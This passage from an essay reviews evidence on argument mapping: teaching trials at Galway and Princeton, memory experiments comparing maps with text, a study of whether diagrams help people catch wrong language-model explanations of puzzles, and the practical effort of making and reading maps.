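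The closest thing to such a test is *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping (2011)*, a trial with 81 psychology students at the University of Galway. Over eight weeks, one group learned mapping, another learned to write hierarchical outlines, and a control group learned neither. Afterwards, both trained groups scored higher than the control group on inductive reasoning. The mapping group also scored higher than the control group on evaluation, and the outlining group did so on analysis. The mapping and outlining groups did not differ significantly, but with about 27 students in each group, only a difference of more than about half a standard deviation would have been significant. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for maps.

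The best test is in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018). At Princeton, 105 first-year students took a seminar between 2013 and 2017 in which they mapped passages from professional philosophy in groups of two or three. They also spent about five and a half hours a week on mapping homework, which instructors commented on in detail. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted to take the seminar but could not get a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, at the start and end of the semester.

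Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the others answered 0.5 more, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. But the seminar students had started lower, at 15.9 correct answers against 17.4, so some of their improvement may have been regression to the mean. After adjusting for the first score, Cullen and colleagues estimated the seminar's advantage at about 1.5 questions, which was still statistically significant. A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also rated the seminar students' essays higher for structure, accuracy and understanding than those of students in a lecture course.

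The control students had no training in analysing arguments, so Cullen and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from drawing maps and how much from an intensive course with close feedback. They were already running laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with matching prose descriptions.

The earlier gains may also look larger because of the test used to measure them. In studies where students took both the LSAT questions and the California test that Melbourne used, their gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Cullen and colleagues point out that the California test has low internal consistency, and that its two versions share some questions and differ in difficulty.

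Eva van der Brugge, who worked on the Princeton study, had also reviewed new data from a 2011–2012 Melbourne project that combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques and had mixed results. *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (van der Brugge, 2018) concludes that the case for mapping is the clearest of any method, probably because a map gives teachers and students something to work on together. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. A teacher looking at a student's map can see at once that the student has treated two linked premises as separate reasons, which might take much longer to discover from an essay. If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on having the teacher there, and a reviewer who only receives a map should not expect it.

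### Remembering and understanding one argument

The Galway researchers also tested what people take in from a single map. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three experiments in which first-year students studied an argument and then tried to fill in its reasons and objections from memory. The researchers expected maps to help by reducing the load on memory.

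In the first experiment, 131 students had ten minutes to study 30 statements about whether computers can think, taken from Robert Horn's maps of that controversy. Half read them as text and half as a map. Some sat in a lecture hall and others alone in a booth. In the second experiment, 286 students had 15 minutes to study either 30 or 50 statements from arguments about whether aggression has biological causes, and 199 of them returned a week later for another test. The table gives the average marks for recall.

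| What students studied | When they were tested | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 30 statements, in a lecture hall (out of 28) | Immediately | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Computers, 30 statements, alone (out of 28) | Immediately | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Aggression, 30 statements (out of 24) | Immediately | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Aggression, 30 statements (out of 24) | A week later | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Aggression, 50 statements (out of 24) | Immediately | 5.3 | 6.5 |
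| Aggression, 50 statements (out of 24) | A week later | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Students who had read maps remembered significantly more immediately afterwards, but the advantage was no longer significant a week later. If anything, maps helped less with the longer argument than with the shorter one. Dwyer and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a longer argument puts more strain on memory.

The maps made no significant difference to how well students understood the argument. In the first experiment's comprehension test, students had to decide whether each of 12 statements from the argument supported or opposed the claim that computers can think, which a reader can work out from a map by following the lines upward. Those who had read the text averaged 7.1 in the lecture hall and 7.4 alone, while those who had read the map averaged 6.6 and 6.5. Guessing would give 6, so hardly anyone had understood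 the argument, and the test provided little evidence about either format. The students had also had only one lecture on thinking skills and mapping, whereas they had been reading prose for most of their lives.

In the third experiment, 136 students read a text about the right to bear arms. One group then filled in 12 blank boxes on a map, another filled in 12 blank lines in an outline, and the third summarised the text on a blank page. Average recall was 9.4 out of 24 for the map group, 7.8 for the outline group and 4.8 for the summary group. The map and outline groups both recalled significantly more than the summary group, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the map and the outline already contained 18 of the 30 statements in their proper places, while the summary group had to organise everything themselves.

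Dwyer and colleagues found no significant difference between maps and outlines after adjusting for verbal and spatial ability. They suggest that the hierarchy matters more for memory than the boxes and arrows do, which fits their trial with 81 students and supports Holloway's case for text. But the gap between 9.4 and 7.8 is not negligible, and a larger experiment might find that diagrams do help. Until somebody runs one, a council that sets out its case as an indented list has little reason to redraw it as a map.

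### Catching a mistake

Studies of error-finding need arguments whose mistakes the researchers already know. Published safety arguments are poor material for this because expert readers disagree about what is wrong with them. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead used puzzles with known answers and had a language model argue for a wrong answer in some of them.

Their program, also called Graphionale, shows a language model's explanation of its answer as an argument map. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first built the map, and the program then turned it into a diagram and a written version with the same content. Each box in the diagram held a shortened statement, and the full text appeared when the reader pointed at the box. Colours and line styles distinguished support from objections, and readers could open or close branches. The written version had headings and bullet points, like an ordinary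 chatbot answer.

The researchers randomly assigned 204 participants to diagrams or text and to verbal or visual puzzles. In the verbal puzzles, participants had to work out, for example, when somebody could have gone to the park, given where that person was at other times, or who ended up with which object after a series of swaps. In the visual puzzles, they had to identify the figure that completed a pattern. Each participant did 5 easy and 10 hard puzzles. They answered each puzzle, read an explanation and could then change their answer. In five of the puzzles, one easy and four hard, the explanation supported a wrong answer.

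Wang and colleagues measured over-trust as the share of those five puzzles in which the participant followed the wrong explanation, and error correction as the share in which the participant rejected it and chose the right answer.

On the verbal puzzles, diagrams reduced over-trust by 14 percentage points and increased error correction by 13. Only the hard puzzles showed a benefit, with over-trust falling by 20 points and error correction rising by 18. Each participant saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong explanation, so the lack of benefit on easy puzzles is weak evidence that maps don't help with simple arguments.

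Participants did worse with diagrams than with text on both easy and hard visual puzzles. Error correction was 23 points lower, and participants rejected correct explanations more often, by 19 points. This is probably because a box of words about a pattern doesn't help people check the pattern itself. Participants had to keep the picture in mind while reading the diagram, and many asked for highlighting on the picture instead.

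In both cases, people preferred the format that worked less well for them. People given verbal puzzles rated the diagrams as less satisfying, harder to use and more demanding than text. People given visual puzzles found the diagrams more engaging, satisfying and helpful, though also more demanding, and they spent less time on each puzzle (28 seconds against 37). A council that asked residents which format they liked would therefore learn little about which one helped them find errors.

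The benefit on verbal puzzles may also depend on how much the reader enjoys effortful thinking. In an exploratory analysis by Wang and colleagues, diagrams reduced over-trust by 20 points among participants who enjoy it more and made no reliable difference among the rest. Across both kinds of puzzle, those who enjoy it more also became more likely to reject correct explanations when they had diagrams.

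This is the most direct evidence that a map can help someone catch a mistake, but it comes from one experiment. The participants could, at least in principle, solve the puzzles themselves using only the information in the question. A reviewer of the council's case usually can't work out independently whether the roundabout reduced crashes. The experiment also counted a mistake as caught when a participant changed to the right answer, so participants did not have to say which box or line was wrong.

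Before the experiment, two people inspected 60 explanations that argued for wrong answers. Half contained a wrong conclusion drawn from valid evidence, 43% contained false or irrelevant evidence, and only 17% left out something essential. The experiment used a similar mix of errors. The first two kinds appear in a diagram as a line or a box, but the speed limit was missing from the council's map. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a map would help anyone notice that omission.

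It does suggest that reading a map can help people judge a conclusion. But in the tests of Confidence Reasoning Graphs, a language model that read a finished graph and then gave an overall judgement remained far too confident. The two results may not conflict, because the model was judging long records of software work, while the people were solving short puzzles.

### The work of drawing and reading maps

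Making a good map is hard even for able students. Twardy found that the most common mistake was to draw linked premises as separate reasons. The students had memorized the Rabbit Rule, but they broke it in nearly every map for the first half of the semester. Twardy thinks people do not notice that premises are missing from the page because they fill them in mentally.

Teaching with argument maps also takes a lot of work. Butchart and colleagues say that marking maps takes time and expertise, partly because there is often more than one correct way to map an argument. Model answers are quicker, but a student whose map differs from the model may not know whether the difference matters. The program at Monash gave instant feedback by comparing each choice with a map that a lecturer had prepared, and a set of eight to ten such exercises took a few hours to prepare. Van Gelder says people who can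 teach mapping well are in short supply, and Davies and colleagues recommend an experienced instructor and a lot of practice for anyone who wants to become an expert.

After a short introduction, people may like maps even if mapping doesn't save them time. In *The effectiveness of a single intervention of computer-aided argument mapping*, Carrington, Chen and colleagues (2011) gave accounting and marketing students in Melbourne one 50-minute session, then had them use maps in class for the rest of the semester. In a survey, 68% of the accounting students and 59% of the marketing students agreed that mapping was effective overall. Only 37% and 28% agreed that it had saved them time writing essays, and more marketing students disagreed than agreed. These are opinions, and the same students might have rated any new method well. Only 25 of the 182 marketing students took a reasoning test both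 before and after.

Groups can also build a map together. In the Deliberatorium, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and on the debating website Kialo, users add reasons and objections to a shared structure instead of posting replies in a forum. Wang and colleagues write that systems like the Deliberatorium help people combine complex information better than text discussion does, but they cite an introduction by the Deliberatorium's developer for this, and their own experiment did not involve groups. On a shared map, unlike in a forum, somebody has to decide whether each comment is new, which claim it bears on, and whether it joins an existing reason or starts another. Twardy's students had trouble with the last decision even after weeks of teaching, so a public map would probably need trained editors.

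Reading a map takes less work than making one, but large maps can still tire readers. When Wang and colleagues showed an early version of their diagrams to ten people who used language models every day, one complained of having to "keep dragging around" a long diagram, and another said that full sentences in the boxes were like reading the text again. One participant suggested a limit of three or four layers, with three to five boxes in each. The council's argument would fit within that limit, but a Wigmore chart with 613 propositions would exceed it.

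Graphionale's users gave their highest rating, 5.7 out of 7, to being able to open branches only when they wanted to. This makes a large map easier to read, but a reviewer looking for mistakes still has to open every branch.
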